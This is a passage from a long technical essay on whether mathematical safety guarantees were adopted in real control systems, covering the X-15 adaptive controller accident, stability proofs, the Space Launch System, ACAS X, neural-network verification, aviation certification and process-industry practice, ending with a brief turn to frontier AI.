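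3. The gain rises until the surfaces start to tremble, which means that the aircraft is on the verge of instability.
4. If the trembling exceeds a preset size, the gain falls.

The designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data or air-pressure sensors. Over 65 flights from December 1961, the system gave nearly the same response in most conditions and damped the aircraft's oscillations early in re-entry. NASA judged it better than the fixed-gain systems for flights out of the atmosphere.

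Its weakness was step 4. Slack in the mechanical linkages could hide the trembling, so the gain stayed too high. A large command could also saturate the electronics and hide the trembling, so the gain rose when it should have fallen. On two flights this made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll.

### What the X-15 inquiry found

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took this aircraft to 266,000 feet. An electrical disturbance had degraded the controls during the climb, and the aircraft's heading drifted without Adams noticing. It entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, it came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down in a steep dive, with a good chance of recovery. Then the MH-96 began to oscillate, which prevented it from lowering its gain as the air thickened. The control surfaces swung back and forth at their maximum speed.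 Seventeen seconds later the aircraft began to break up under loads of more than 15 g, and Adams died.

The accident board found that Adams had let the aircraft drift off its heading because he was distracted, misread an instrument and possibly had vertigo. It also found that the adaptive system had caused the break-up. However, its two main recommendations were to install a heading display in the control room and to test pilots medically for susceptibility to vertigo, and neither concerned adaptive control.

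In a later NASA review, *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr shift some of the blame. They trace the electrical disturbance to a motor in an experiment that nobody had tested for high altitude. They find no evidence that disorientation impaired Adams during the climb or the experiments, and they think ground control could probably have saved the flight by aborting it early. They list the MH-96's tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a known problem, and conclude that Adams would probably have prevented the final oscillation if he had switched the system off. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the accident the only one in aerospace flight to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

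When the MH-96 flew, nobody had yet proved a stability theorem for such a system. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduce the accident in a detailed simulation and argue that a modern "provably correct" design would have kept the aircraft safe. Their simulation supports this for the failure they modelled, but it can't show how the new design would have handled the slack linkages and noisy electronics of a real X-15 on other flights.

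### The proofs of around 1980

Early adaptive controllers often used the MIT rule, which moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the current error. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, write that engineers found this could make a system unstable, especially if the adjustment lagged behind the error. Researchers then looked for adjustment rules with a proof of stability.

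A small example contains the main idea. Let x be the error in an aircraft's pitch rate, and suppose that it follows

dx/dt = ax + u

where u is the control and nobody knows the number a. The controller applies u = −θx, and raises its gain θ whenever there is an error:

dθ/dt = γx²

Now define a quantity that combines the error with the distance of the gain from a + 1, a value that would certainly be high enough:

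V = x²/2 + (θ − a − 1)²/(2γ)

Substituting the two equations gives dV/dt = −x². V can't go below zero, and it keeps falling while any error remains, so the error must approach zero. This holds for every value of a. If a = 2, γ = 1 and the error starts at 1 with a gain of zero, the error first grows to 2.24, then shrinks toward zero as the gain settles at 4.24. V is a Lyapunov function, the standard tool for such proofs.

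Real controllers have many parameters and usually can't measure everything they need, which makes the proofs much harder. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) dates the first full proofs for the main discrete-time methods to the end of the 1970s, "under some ideal conditions". In the example, those conditions are that the error follows the equation exactly, *a* never changes, the sensor is perfect and the control acts instantly.

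Suppose instead that the control acts after a delay of 0.05 seconds. The loop then becomes unstable once the gain passes about 30. The adjustment rule never lowers the gain, and constant vibration keeps the measured error jittering. If the square of that error averages 0.01, the gain rises by 0.01 every second, and the aircraft flies well for about 43 minutes, until the gain has climbed from 4.24 to 30.

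Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that the existing algorithms had this weakness in general. Every model of an aircraft leaves out some fast behaviour, such as wing bending or actuator lag. Rohrs and colleagues found that commands oscillating at certain frequencies, or a small persistent disturbance in the measurements, could drive the gain up without limit until it excited the behaviour the model left out. The theorems were correct, but almost every real machine violated their assumptions. The paper caused years of argument, and its 1985 journal version appeared with a commentary by Karl Åström, a leading figure in the field.

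Annaswamy and Fradkov describe two families of remedies. One requires commands varied enough to keep revealing the true parameters. The other modifies the adjustment rule, for instance by adding a leak that pulls the gain down:

dθ/dt = γx² − σθ

With σ = 0.01, the gain in the example no longer drifts towards 30, but the error settles at about 0.14 instead of dying away. This is because the gain would decay without some error to sustain it. The newer theorems allow for bounded disturbances and some unmodelled behaviour, but they guarantee only that the error stays small, and someone still has to establish how large the disturbances and unmodelled behaviour can be.

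### The dispute over L1

L1 adaptive control, developed from the mid-2000s by Naira Hovakimyan, Chengyu Cao and others, was the most ambitious attempt to make such promises useful to flight engineers. Its estimates of unknown forces can change very fast, but a filter between the estimates and the control surfaces lets only slower corrections through. Its developers claim in *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control* that this separates adaptation from robustness, so engineers can make adaptation as fast as they like and the loop will still tolerate some minimum extra delay. The theory also gives error bounds that engineers can calculate before the flight. *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues, 2011) presented the method as suitable for aircraft, nuclear plants and operating rooms.

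*L1 Adaptive Controller* (2019) cites flight tests of L1 adaptive control, including several on AirSTAR, NASA's remotely piloted scale model of an airliner. A team that included Gregory and Valavani designed another set of tests, on a small unmanned aircraft, around the counterexample that Rohrs and colleagues had published. The team reported that the controller stayed stable and predictable, though the tests covered only one family of difficulties on one small aircraft. Valavani had co-written the counterexample, which makes this a fairer test than a demonstration on a problem the developers had picked to suit their method.

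In 2014 several of the best-known researchers in adaptive control criticised the theory of L1 adaptive control. Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *L1-Adaptive Control*, analysed a simple system whose full state the controller can measure, and concluded that adding the filter makes a standard adaptive controller perform worse. *What is L1 adaptive control* calls comparisons in the method's favour misleading because they don't isolate the cause of the improvement, and points out that filters were already common in adaptive control. Hovakimyan's group published a point-by-point rebuttal.

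The flight tests can't settle this argument, because the critics accept that an L1 controller can fly an aircraft. They dispute that its robustness comes from the filter, and a test of that would have to compare it with an equally well-tuned older design. It is more awkward for a certifying authority that experts who agreed on the equations disagreed in public about the value of the guarantee.

### Whether any adaptive controller entered service

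Some adaptive controllers did enter service, though mostly without a complete proof. *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, a paper by Thompson and Welsh from the X-15 period, describes the systems that NASA had evaluated in flight as experimental or prototype. The F-111 bomber, which entered service in 1967, had automatic gain adjustment, but its designers worked before the stability proofs existed. The Joint Direct Attack Munition, a guided bomb, is a stronger candidate for a deployed system shaped by the theory. Kevin Wise and Eugene Lavretsky of Boeing have described a robust adaptive autopilot for it that went into production. Lavretsky also co-wrote the X-15 reanalysis, so the link to the theory is direct, but a bomb carries no crew and no civil authority has to certify it.

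The best-documented case is NASA's Space Launch System, the rocket that sends the Orion capsule towards the Moon. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, explain that a conventional controller steers the rocket and an adaptive component multiplies its commands by a number k. Leaving out some filtering, k follows

(1/c) · dk/dt = Kₑyₑ − Kₛyₛ − (k − 1)

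The first term raises k when the rocket responds too sluggishly. The second lowers it when rapid oscillation appears in the commands, a sign that the rocket is bending or its fuel is sloshing. The third pulls k back to 1, where the adaptive component has no effect. Fixed limits keep k between 0.5 and 2.

NASA's engineers acknowledge that the second term comes from the X-15's controller, the MH-96, but they reversed the principle that had made it dangerous. The MH-96 raised its gain until the aircraft trembled, whereas the rocket's controller returns to a trusted setting unless something goes wrong. The limits on its gain also match an old rule of thumb that a rocket should stay stable if its gain halves or doubles. Stability at every constant gain in that range doesn't guarantee stability while the gain is changing, so the engineers analyzed varying gains separately.

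The designers used the theory to prove stability for a modified version of the first and third terms, and changed the design to bring it closer to what the proof required. They knew of no proof technique that applied to the second term, so they used an approximate method and simulations designed to make the system fail. In 2013 they had also flown the controller along 95 trajectories on an F/A-18 fighter that imitated the rocket's slow response.

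On the rocket's first flight, in November 2022, k mostly stayed within 10% of 1. Its largest movements came as the boosters burned out and were within the predicted range. This is good evidence that the component does no harm but, because nothing failed, only weak evidence that it would rescue a failing rocket. The rocket first carried astronauts in April 2026 (Drake, 2026, *NASA's Artemis II launched on first crewed moon mission*). The adaptive component is part of the rocket's baseline design, though that alone doesn't prove it was active on the crewed flight.

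By the adoption test, the rocket comes closer than any system described so far to having a guarantee in force, but only for part of the algorithm. Its owners checked the proof's assumptions for their vehicle and limited what the adaptive part could do where the proof did not apply. They also had it learn only a single multiplier for each axis.

### ACAS X, a policy stored as a table

The collision-avoidance system on most airliners, TCAS II, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote its rules by hand over many years. For its successor, ACAS X, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and MIT Lincoln Laboratory computed the rules from a Markov decision process.

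In the version for large aircraft, the state consists mainly of the difference in altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the number of seconds until they come close horizontally, and the advice already in force. The actions are pieces of advice, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" or no alert at all. A near collision, defined as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has a high cost. Alerts and reversals of advice have small costs. Dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment of closest approach:

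J(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′|s, a) · J(s′)]

J(s) is the lowest expected total penalty from state s onwards. Suppose a near collision has a penalty of 1 and an alert has a penalty of 0.001. The system then alerts when doing so lowers the probability of a near collision by more than 0.001. The designers tuned the real penalties by running the system through many simulated encounters. A computer solves the equation in advance for every state on a grid, and the aircraft carries the results as a table.

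ACAS X does not learn in flight, and its designers specified the probabilities instead of having a learner estimate them. It therefore uses the mathematics behind reinforcement learning, but not safe exploration. It also has no constraint in the sense of a constrained Markov decision process. A near collision is one cost among several, so the optimal table may allow a tiny risk of one to avoid many needless alerts.

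In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published an analysis of when the advice is safe regardless of probabilities. They calculated the states from which a pilot who follows a given piece of advice will certainly avoid a near collision, and proved the result with a computer theorem prover. Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude and will meet in 20 seconds. One pilot is told to climb, takes 5 seconds to react, then accelerates upwards at a quarter of g to 1,500 feet per minute. By the time the aircraft meet, that pilot has gained about 336 feet, well over the required 100. If the advice came only 8 seconds before the meeting, the pilot would gain 36 feet, so it would be too late.

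The basic proof assumes that the other aircraft holds a steady course and vertical speed, that the pilot responds within the stated limits, and that the sensors are right. Jeannin and colleagues also covered advice that is unsafe if the pilot follows it to the end but leaves time for better advice later. This matters because the system updates its advice every second.

They then compared the proved regions with the real tables and found states in which following the advice could lead to a near collision, even though other advice would have avoided it. Their proof therefore established a standard for judging the tables, not that the tables were safe.

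Jeannin and colleagues worked closely with the development team and repeated the comparison on a newer version of the tables, so the counterexamples reached engineers who could act on them while the design was still changing. It is harder to tell which entries changed because of the proof, since the team was also retuning the tables after simulations and flight tests. The designers could reasonably have left some entries alone if correcting the entry for a very rare state would have caused more false alarms in common ones.

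RTCA and EUROCAE, which write standards for aviation equipment in the United States and Europe, published the standard for the large-aircraft version in 2018 and one for ACAS Xu, the version for larger drones, in 2020. Manufacturers can build to these standards, but airliners still usually carried TCAS II in the mid-2020s.

### A neural network in place of the table

The tables take up gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics, so researchers working on ACAS Xu trained neural networks to approximate them in a few megabytes. A network might match a table almost perfectly and still give absurd advice in some untested state. Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) therefore developed a tool, *Reluplex*, to search for such states systematically.

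*Reluplex* analysed 45 networks, each with 300 internal units that output the larger of zero and their input. If an engineer fixes which units output zero, the network becomes a set of linear equations that a computer can check quickly. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* avoids checking most of them by starting with the linear part of the problem and splitting a unit into its two cases only when necessary.

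A typical property was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Katz and colleagues proved several such properties and found a counterexample to another. Each property covers only a single piece of advice, so none shows that an aircraft that follows the network for a minute will avoid a collision. Jeannin and colleagues studied something closer to that.

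The published ACAS Xu standard uses tables, although some readers assume that aircraft use the networks because they became a well-known standard benchmark for verification tools. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour, De Grancey and colleagues were still proposing a way to make networks certifiable, by keeping the original table as a fallback for every region where the network fails verification. The networks are best graded as a research prototype, with no sign of regular service.

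### Taking the controls from a pilot

The automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, uses no learning but has a better record of saving lives than any learned controller described here. The US Air Force began installing it on F-16s in 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g and returns control to the pilot.

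The calculation resembles the one for a robot approaching a wall. An F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 200 m/s loses 141 m of altitude if it takes a second to roll upright. It loses another 299 m in the pull-up, which follows a curve with a radius of about 1,020 m at about 4 g after subtracting gravity. The system must therefore act at least 440 m above the ground. If a heavy load limits the aircraft to a net 3 g, recovery takes 539 m, and a system that assumed 440 m would act about 100 m too late.

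The system intervenes late because fighter pilots fly low on purpose, though acting earlier would be safer in theory. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not impede" above avoiding the collision itself because they expected pilots to switch off a system that interfered with their work. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. In a well-known 2016 case, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive. These counts rest on reviews of individual incidents, and they are persuasive because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has few other ways to survive.

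Auto GCAS is a run-time filter on a human pilot's commands. It shows that pilots and an air force will accept such a filter if it hardly ever intervenes. Its safety case depends on physics, terrain data and years of flight tests, so it isn't evidence for a safe-learning guarantee.

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School modified so that experimental software can fly it. In a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, teams used reinforcement learning in simulators to train policies to fly the aircraft in place of a pilot. In September 2023 it flew mock dogfights under this learned control against a human pilot in an ordinary F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other.

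The aircraft disengages the experimental software if it exceeds limits on loads and flight conditions, and two safety pilots on board could take over at any time. DARPA reported that they didn't need to during the dogfights. Over 21 flights, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The learners trained on the ground and didn't explore in the air, and engineers loaded the revised software for the next flight. By the adoption test, this is a trial of a learned controller inside conventional safeguards. The structure resembles Simplex, but test pilots have long flown with a way to disconnect an experimental system.

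### What certifiers will accept

Civil aviation software normally follows a standard called DO-178C, which requires developers to write detailed requirements, trace every piece of code to a requirement, and test it. A 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets them replace some tests with formal proofs, so the industry does not object to proof itself. Neural networks run into trouble earlier, at the tracing step, because nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement, and the requirement itself may be only "recognise a runway".

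One approach is to certify the system around the network rather than the network itself. ASTM F3269, a standard practice first issued in 2017 and revised in 2021, describes how to bound the behavior of an aircraft system that contains a complex function by using a monitor and a trusted fallback, as in Simplex. It is the clearest sign of run-time filter theory in aviation's own documents. Developers who follow the standard must still show that the architecture works on their own aircraft.

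The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has also tried to make the learned part itself certifiable, through an approach it calls learning assurance. Developers must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data cover those conditions, keep test data separate, and check that the installed model behaves like the trained one. EASA's March 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It deals with supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning, which most safe-exploration theorems concern, for later.

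Formal methods have a place in this scheme. In a 2023 project called *ForMuLA*, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace tried them on a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. They checked, for example, that small changes in the input can't cause large changes in the estimate. Such a proof can replace many tests of that property. It doesn't show that the estimate is right, since a network that always gave the same answer would also pass.

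These routes still don't cover learning during flight. EASA's 2024 guidance requires developers to freeze the model before approval. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, also from 2024, likewise distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Under this approach, a neural network that updated itself in flight would be uncertified, but a manufacturer may collect data in service, retrain on the ground and apply for approval of the new version. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed regulatory material for trustworthy AI, which, like the earlier documents, is not binding.

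## Why guarantees were or were not adopted

Certification rules help to explain why no airliner carries a controller that learns in flight, but guarantees are just as rare in systems that need no licence, such as video recommenders and data-centre fans. The table compares the main deployed systems, starting with the one that came closest to operating under a guarantee.

| System | Most relevant guarantee | Degree of adoption | What protected the system |
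|---|---|---|---|
| Space Launch System | Stability of an adaptive gain | Guarantee in force for part of the algorithm | Conventional controller, fixed limits on the gain |
| Swiss proton accelerator | Safe exploration | Method without its guarantee | Automatic interlock, operators |
| DeepThermal coal plants | Limit on average cost | Method without its guarantee | Operators, existing controls |
| Taobao bidding | Limit on value lost while exploring | Method without its guarantee (trial) | Small bid changes, live measurement |
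| Flippy 2 kitchen robot | Run-time filter | Method without its guarantee (trial) | Glass pane between arm and workers |
| Mobileye test fleet | Rules for safe distance | Method without its guarantee | The rules, with assumed braking limits |
| Kuaishou video app | Limit on average cost | Design influence | A/B test |
| Google server floor | Safe exploration | Design influence (trial) | Range taken from past records |
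| Buildings in the Trane trials | Run-time filter | Design influence at most (trial) | The buildings' ordinary rules |
| Google chilled-water plants | Run-time filter | None shown | Eight engineering safeguards |
| Meta data centres | Safe exploration | None shown | Training in a simulator |
| Chinese data centre | Limit on average cost | None shown | Gradual handover of cooling units |
| X-62A fighter | Run-time filter | None shown (trial) | Safety pilots, automatic disengagement |
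| Waymo robotaxis | Rules for safe distance | None shown | Safety review, testing |

Fourteen systems are too few for statistics, and the sample includes only systems with published accounts. But a good explanation has to fit both the five systems that use a method without its guarantee and the five that show no sign of the theory.

### Assumptions nobody can check, and bounds nobody can use

Five systems run a method without its guarantee. In each case, an assumption behind the guarantee failed or nobody checked it. These assumptions concerned things such as the Swiss magnets, the Taobao market and the brakes of another car.

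Constants that engineers can't measure and bounds that don't help them make decisions are largely one problem. An engineer who can't measure a constant has to guess high to be safe, and the resulting bound is too cautious to be useful, as with constrained policy optimisation and the original SafeOpt.

This explains why the five systems lost the guarantee, but not why other teams left out the method too. Google's engineers explored their server floor without the 2017 method, although three of them had helped write it.

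Engineers in industry also had a use for at least one kind of bound. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, report that plant engineers had no tool for judging when a test had produced enough data for a model, so they generally tested for too long. The confidence bound in Google's 2017 method addresses that problem. Yet of the companies in the 2003 survey, only Honeywell let engineers use an estimate of the model's error when designing the controller.

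### The work of writing a specification

The Trane trials needed 83 limits, some of which contradicted each other. Refinery engineers had the same problem decades earlier with model-predictive control, the planning method Google also used on its server floor. Early versions combined all the goals into a single score, and as the control problems grew larger, engineers struggled to turn a plant's requirements into consistent weights. Some vendors began ranking the limits, so that a controller that can't satisfy all of them drops the least important first.

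The labour of writing specifications did not stop refineries and chemical plants from using the method. Qin and Badgwell list one controller for an olefins plant with 603 outputs and 283 inputs. Companies will evidently write a very long specification if it is profitable, so the work looks more like an expense than a barrier. The work is also much the same with or without a proof, except that a guarantee requires the specification to be complete. The drone that crashed while scoring well on its safety measure shows how easily a specification can miss something.

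### What caution costs

Suppose a furnace must stay below 500 °C and makes more product the hotter it runs. If its temperature varies with a standard deviation of 4 °C, an operator who wants a margin of three standard deviations aims for 488 °C. A controller that cuts the standard deviation to 1 °C lets the operator aim for 497 °C. If a worst-case guarantee then requires an extra margin of 9 °C, the target returns to 488 °C.

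According to Qin and Badgwell, the basic economic case for model-predictive control was that it could move the operating target closer to a limit, since steadier control earns little by itself. One early application earned a refinery $150,000 a year by increasing the flow of a lighter product from a distillation column.

Other cases support the explanation, including Google's narrower operating range and the long gaps that a very cautious self-driving car would need. However, the safe method at the Swiss accelerator matched the human operators, and Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter does not reduce long-run performance. Caution reduces performance mainly when the model is poor and the margin has to cover the unknowns, so part of this obstacle is again the problem of unknown constants.

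### Interlocks, simulators and old records

Existing protection makes a proof less valuable. If an interlock limits the harm from each mistake to an hour of lost beam time, a guarantee that prevents one mistake a month saves twelve hours a year, and checking its assumptions has to take less time than that. Interlocks also make the method easier to try, as they did at the Swiss accelerator. They therefore seem to have encouraged adoption of the methods but discouraged adoption of the guarantees, which fits the second row of the table.

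Simulators and recorded data removed much of the need to explore live, which is the most direct explanation for the Meta and X-62A rows and for walking robots. This explanation fits chemical plants less well. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, a paper from Imperial College London and Shell, rules out running a partly trained controller on a live plant. It also notes that accurate simulators are expensive to build and maintain, so most processes don't have one. It recommends training on old records, although a learner tends to overrate actions that the records don't contain.

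These companies can do without learning-based controllers, although safe exploration ought to be in demand in such an industry. The Imperial and Shell researchers say model-predictive control is the prevailing method, and cite a polyethylene producer that used it with real-time optimisation to shorten changes between products by 25 to 50% and raise output by 7%. A new learning method has to outperform model-predictive control, whether or not it has a formal guarantee.

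Their own proposal, tested on a simulated reactor, is a learned safety layer that adjusts each action to lower its predicted cost. The layer borrows from stability theory the idea of a quantity that should keep falling, but they don't train it to meet the conditions of a proof. Offline training can't explain the missing guarantee either, because a policy trained on records could still have a guarantee for its operation.

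### Unrealistic benchmarks

Brescia, Maci and colleagues (2023) concluded that the usual safe-learning benchmarks demonstrate the ideas but can widen the gap between research and industrial use. Their paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Navigation of a Driveable Vertical Mast Lift*, tested several safe-learning algorithms on the task of driving an industrial lift that raises workers to high places.

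Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint in *SafeOR-Gym*, a project by Purdue University and ExxonMobil. Most benchmarks, they say, are robotics and control tasks with continuous actions, whereas a power company also has to decide which generators to switch on, and a generator that starts must run for a minimum time. The team built nine planning and scheduling tasks of this kind and tested five algorithms, including constrained policy optimisation. The algorithms handled some tasks but failed badly on others.

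A lack of good benchmarks can't be the main reason the guarantees were not adopted, though better ones would probably help. Existing benchmarks most resemble robots, yet robot makers have not adopted the guarantees either. Researchers have also had a public simulation of a chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, since 1993.

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Gabriel Dulac-Arnold, Daniel Mankowitz and Todd Hester, lists nine difficulties that engineers face in applying reinforcement learning to real systems. Safety constraints are one of them, along with scarce data from the live system, long delays between action and effect, rewards with several competing parts, and operators who want to understand what a policy is doing. Even a perfect theorem about safe exploration would not solve most of these problems.

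### A rule for deciding when to deploy

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, argue that industry lacks a principled way to decide whether a finished policy is safe to deploy. Safe-learning methods, they say, deal with training and take deployment for granted. In their scheme, the operator first writes a "contract" that describes the noise, delays and other disturbances the controller must handle, and how likely each is. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of scenarios drawn from the contract. The procedure has four steps:

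1. Search in simulation for the conditions in which the policy begins to fail.
2. Use a trained model to predict the policy's risk from the results.
3. Compare the model's predictions with the true labels of about 500 other policies, and set a safety margin that covers at least 90% of its underestimates.
4. Deploy the policy if the predicted risk plus the margin is at most 5%. Reject it if the prediction alone is above 5%. Otherwise abstain and keep the conventional controller.

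Under the theorem, the chance that a policy is both approved and unsafe is at most 10%. In simulations of a paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman plant, 4.4% of approved policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best rival method. The procedure reached a definite decision on 88.6% of policies.

This argument fits process plants better than the other entries in the table. Online companies already use A/B tests to decide what to deploy, and DeepThermal had to pass its customers' acceptance checks. The proposed rule also brings back old difficulties. Jang and colleagues call for at least 500 scenarios for each of the 500 comparison policies, or 250,000 runs. At eight hours per run, the comparison would take more than 200 years on a real paper machine. It therefore has to be done in simulation, and the guarantee covers only the simulator. When conditions differed from the contract by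 30%, the share of approved policies that were unsafe rose to 19.4%.

The theorem also assumes that the candidate is a random draw from the same population as the comparison policies. A company would normally submit whichever of its many attempts looked best, and Jang and colleagues list this kind of selection as one way to violate the assumption.

### What industry adopted instead

Most industrial control is much simpler than anything in the table. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller reacts to the present error e, its accumulated total and its rate of change:

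u = K₁e + K₂ ∫e dt + K₃ de/dt

PID controllers still make up the overwhelming majority of basic control loops in the process industries, according to *The people behind feedback and machines* (2026). A PID controller has three numbers for an engineer to set. IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) attributes the success of PID control to well-established tuning rules and to the fact that it generally needs no model of the process. *From PID to ADRC and back* (2023) treats this simplicity as a main reason more advanced methods failed to displace PID, and proposes rewriting an advanced controller in PID form so that plant engineers can tune it without learning the theory.

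In 2018 the industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control, which Tariq Samad chaired, asked its members how much each technology had affected industry and what they expected in five years. IFAC (2019) gives these results, among others:

| Technology | High impact | Low or no impact | High impact expected in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID control | 91% | 0% | 78% |
| Model-predictive control | 62% | 11% | 85% |
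| Robust control (designed to tolerate errors in the model) | 26% | 35% | 42% |
| Adaptive control | 18% | 38% | 44% |

These rankings are opinions from a committee of about 80, and IFAC doesn't state how many replied. PID control also ranked first and model-predictive control second in an earlier survey with 23 replies. Adaptive control, the closest of the four to a learning controller, comes last even though its main stability proofs were almost forty years old.

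Similarly, Qin and Badgwell found only two adaptive model-predictive control products on sale around 2000, despite strong demand for controllers that tune themselves. They attributed the small number to the difficulty of adaptive control on real plants. Self-tuning PID controllers, which have far less to learn, sold very well.

### Refineries did not wait for the proof

Engineers at Shell Oil first used their version of model-predictive control in 1973. Nikolaou, in *Model Predictive Controllers*, suggests that the energy crisis of that year pushed refineries to run closer to their limits, or constraints, which called for a controller that could handle them. Successful systems were running almost two decades before anyone published a rigorous stability proof for the version with constraints. In a survey, vendors reported more than 4,600 applications by 1999, over twice the number in the previous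 survey, and two-thirds of those they classified were in refining. Each vendor decided what to count, so the totals are rough.

Linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, available since the early 1960s, provably keeps almost any linear system stable if the model is perfect. It spread in aerospace, where engineers could build accurate physical models, but hardly at all in refineries. It could not handle constraints, and a refinery's most profitable operating point often lies where several of them meet. Qin and Badgwell think culture may have mattered even more than this limitation, since plant engineers either had never encountered the theory or considered it impractical. Refineries instead adopted methods that handled constraints but had no stability proof.

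The missing proof concerned a real danger. Suppose that raising a boiler's cold water supply by one unit lowers the level reading by 1 cm after one minute, because the cold water shrinks the steam bubbles, but leaves it 2 cm higher than before from the second minute on. A controller that has a perfect model of this but looks only one minute ahead, and is set to raise the level by 1 cm, will cut the supply by one unit. To hold the level there, it must cut another 3 units in the next minute and another 9 in the minute after that. The level stays on target until the valve is fully shut, and then it collapses. A controller that looks two minutes ahead adds water from the start, and the level settles.

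The later theory explains when a controller plans far enough ahead. If the plan covers the whole future, the controller can follow the rest of it after each step, and the remaining penalty is lower by the penalty for the completed step. The lowest predicted total therefore falls at every step, like the quantity V in the proof for the aircraft's pitch rate. A shorter plan gains a new final minute at each step, which can add to the total, so the proof also needs a condition on where the plan ends.

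Aspen Technology had reached something like this condition by another route. Its controller switched itself off if its plan did not end close to the intended steady state, and Qin and Badgwell judged that this effectively made it stable when the model was right. None of the products made full use of the theory. Engineers relied on simulation before start-up and, according to Qin and Badgwell, did not see instability as a serious problem. They asked when a model was good enough, or how to find out why a controller was performing badly. The basic PID loops running beneath the planner probably helped, because they acted every second while the planner acted every minute.

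Like the Trane team later, these products treated limits on valves as absolute but most limits on outcomes as soft, because a strict limit on outcomes can leave the controller with no permitted action or even make the plant unstable. Mayne (2015) gives a theoretical reason for this distinction in *Robust and Stochastic MPC*, noting that disturbances with no maximum size can break any limit on outcomes.

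The theory seems to have changed engineers' understanding more than their products. Nikolaou credits it with giving a strong conceptual framework to a method that began as a set of rules of thumb. Qin and Badgwell expected guarantees against model error to reach commercial products eventually and to shorten tuning. Twelve years later Mayne, a leading theorist of the method, judged some of the proposals too complex and computationally demanding for the process industries.

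### Conditions that helped

The Space Launch System met all the conditions that people usually cite to explain why guarantees are adopted. NASA could model the physics, the adaptive part set one number for each axis, a trusted controller ran underneath, the engineers had to justify the design before flight, and they could analyse the adaptive part separately. One case can't show which of these conditions mattered, but the other cases help identify them.

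**Well-understood physics** made proofs easier to apply in aerospace. In the IFAC survey, 30 to 35% of aerospace respondents saw high impact from robust, adaptive and nonlinear control, compared with about 10% in the process industries. But the physics of cooling a building is also well understood, and that did not lead to a guarantee.

Having few variables helps more in proving a guarantee than in using the method. The proof for the rocket covers a very small adjustment, while refineries ran planners with hundreds of variables and no proof.

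Many rows of the table include a safe fallback, even some with no link to the theory. A fallback lets an operator try almost any controller, so it gives no particular reason to choose one with a guarantee.

Regulators and firms that face liability want an argument that a system is safe, but that argument need not contain a theorem. Waymo's safety case and the IEEE standard for self-driving cars both do without one. To be adopted, a proof has to be cheaper or more convincing than the alternatives, and so far it rarely has been.

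Safety checks that are separate from the learner have the best record of adoption. Flippy's filter, the 3Laws product, Mobileye's rules and the aviation standard for run-time monitors all take this approach. An engineer can analyse such a check once and keep it when the learner changes. However, the resulting guarantee hardly depends on learning, which is a drawback for the theory of safe learning.

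### A young field, or a secretive one

It may be too early to judge whether safe-learning guarantees will shape deployed control systems. The first full stability proofs for adaptive control date from around 1980, and the Space Launch System, which uses an adaptive controller, first flew in 2022. Hans and colleagues published their turbine method in 2008, and SafeOpt dates from 2015. If forty years is the normal delay, guarantees for learning controllers would not be expected to be in use yet.

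The delay affects guarantees more than methods. SafeOpt's approach reached the Swiss control room within seven years, but without the constants its theorem requires. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian control had its proof from the start but had still made little difference to refineries four decades later. The IFAC respondents were hopeful about adaptive control, but this is weak evidence of a coming change because they expected growth for 14 of the 16 technologies on their list.

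Secrecy is harder to rule out, because some company may well be running a safe-learning method that nobody outside has heard of. IFAC concluded from its survey that researchers are broadly unaware of successes outside their own fields. Qin and Badgwell left out controllers that companies such as Eastman Chemical had developed in-house, so their count of 4,600 was too low.

Companies are less likely to hide a guarantee than an algorithm. A company can profit from a secret algorithm, but a control system's owner who has paid to check a theorem's assumptions has good reason to show the result to a regulator, an insurer or a customer. Companies that sell such mathematics, such as 3Laws, advertise it, and Honeywell put the word "robust" in its controller's name.

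## What the record implies for frontier AI

Some researchers want frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, to have mathematical safety guarantees before release. Others doubt this can work, because engineers have rarely managed to use such guarantees on much simpler machines.

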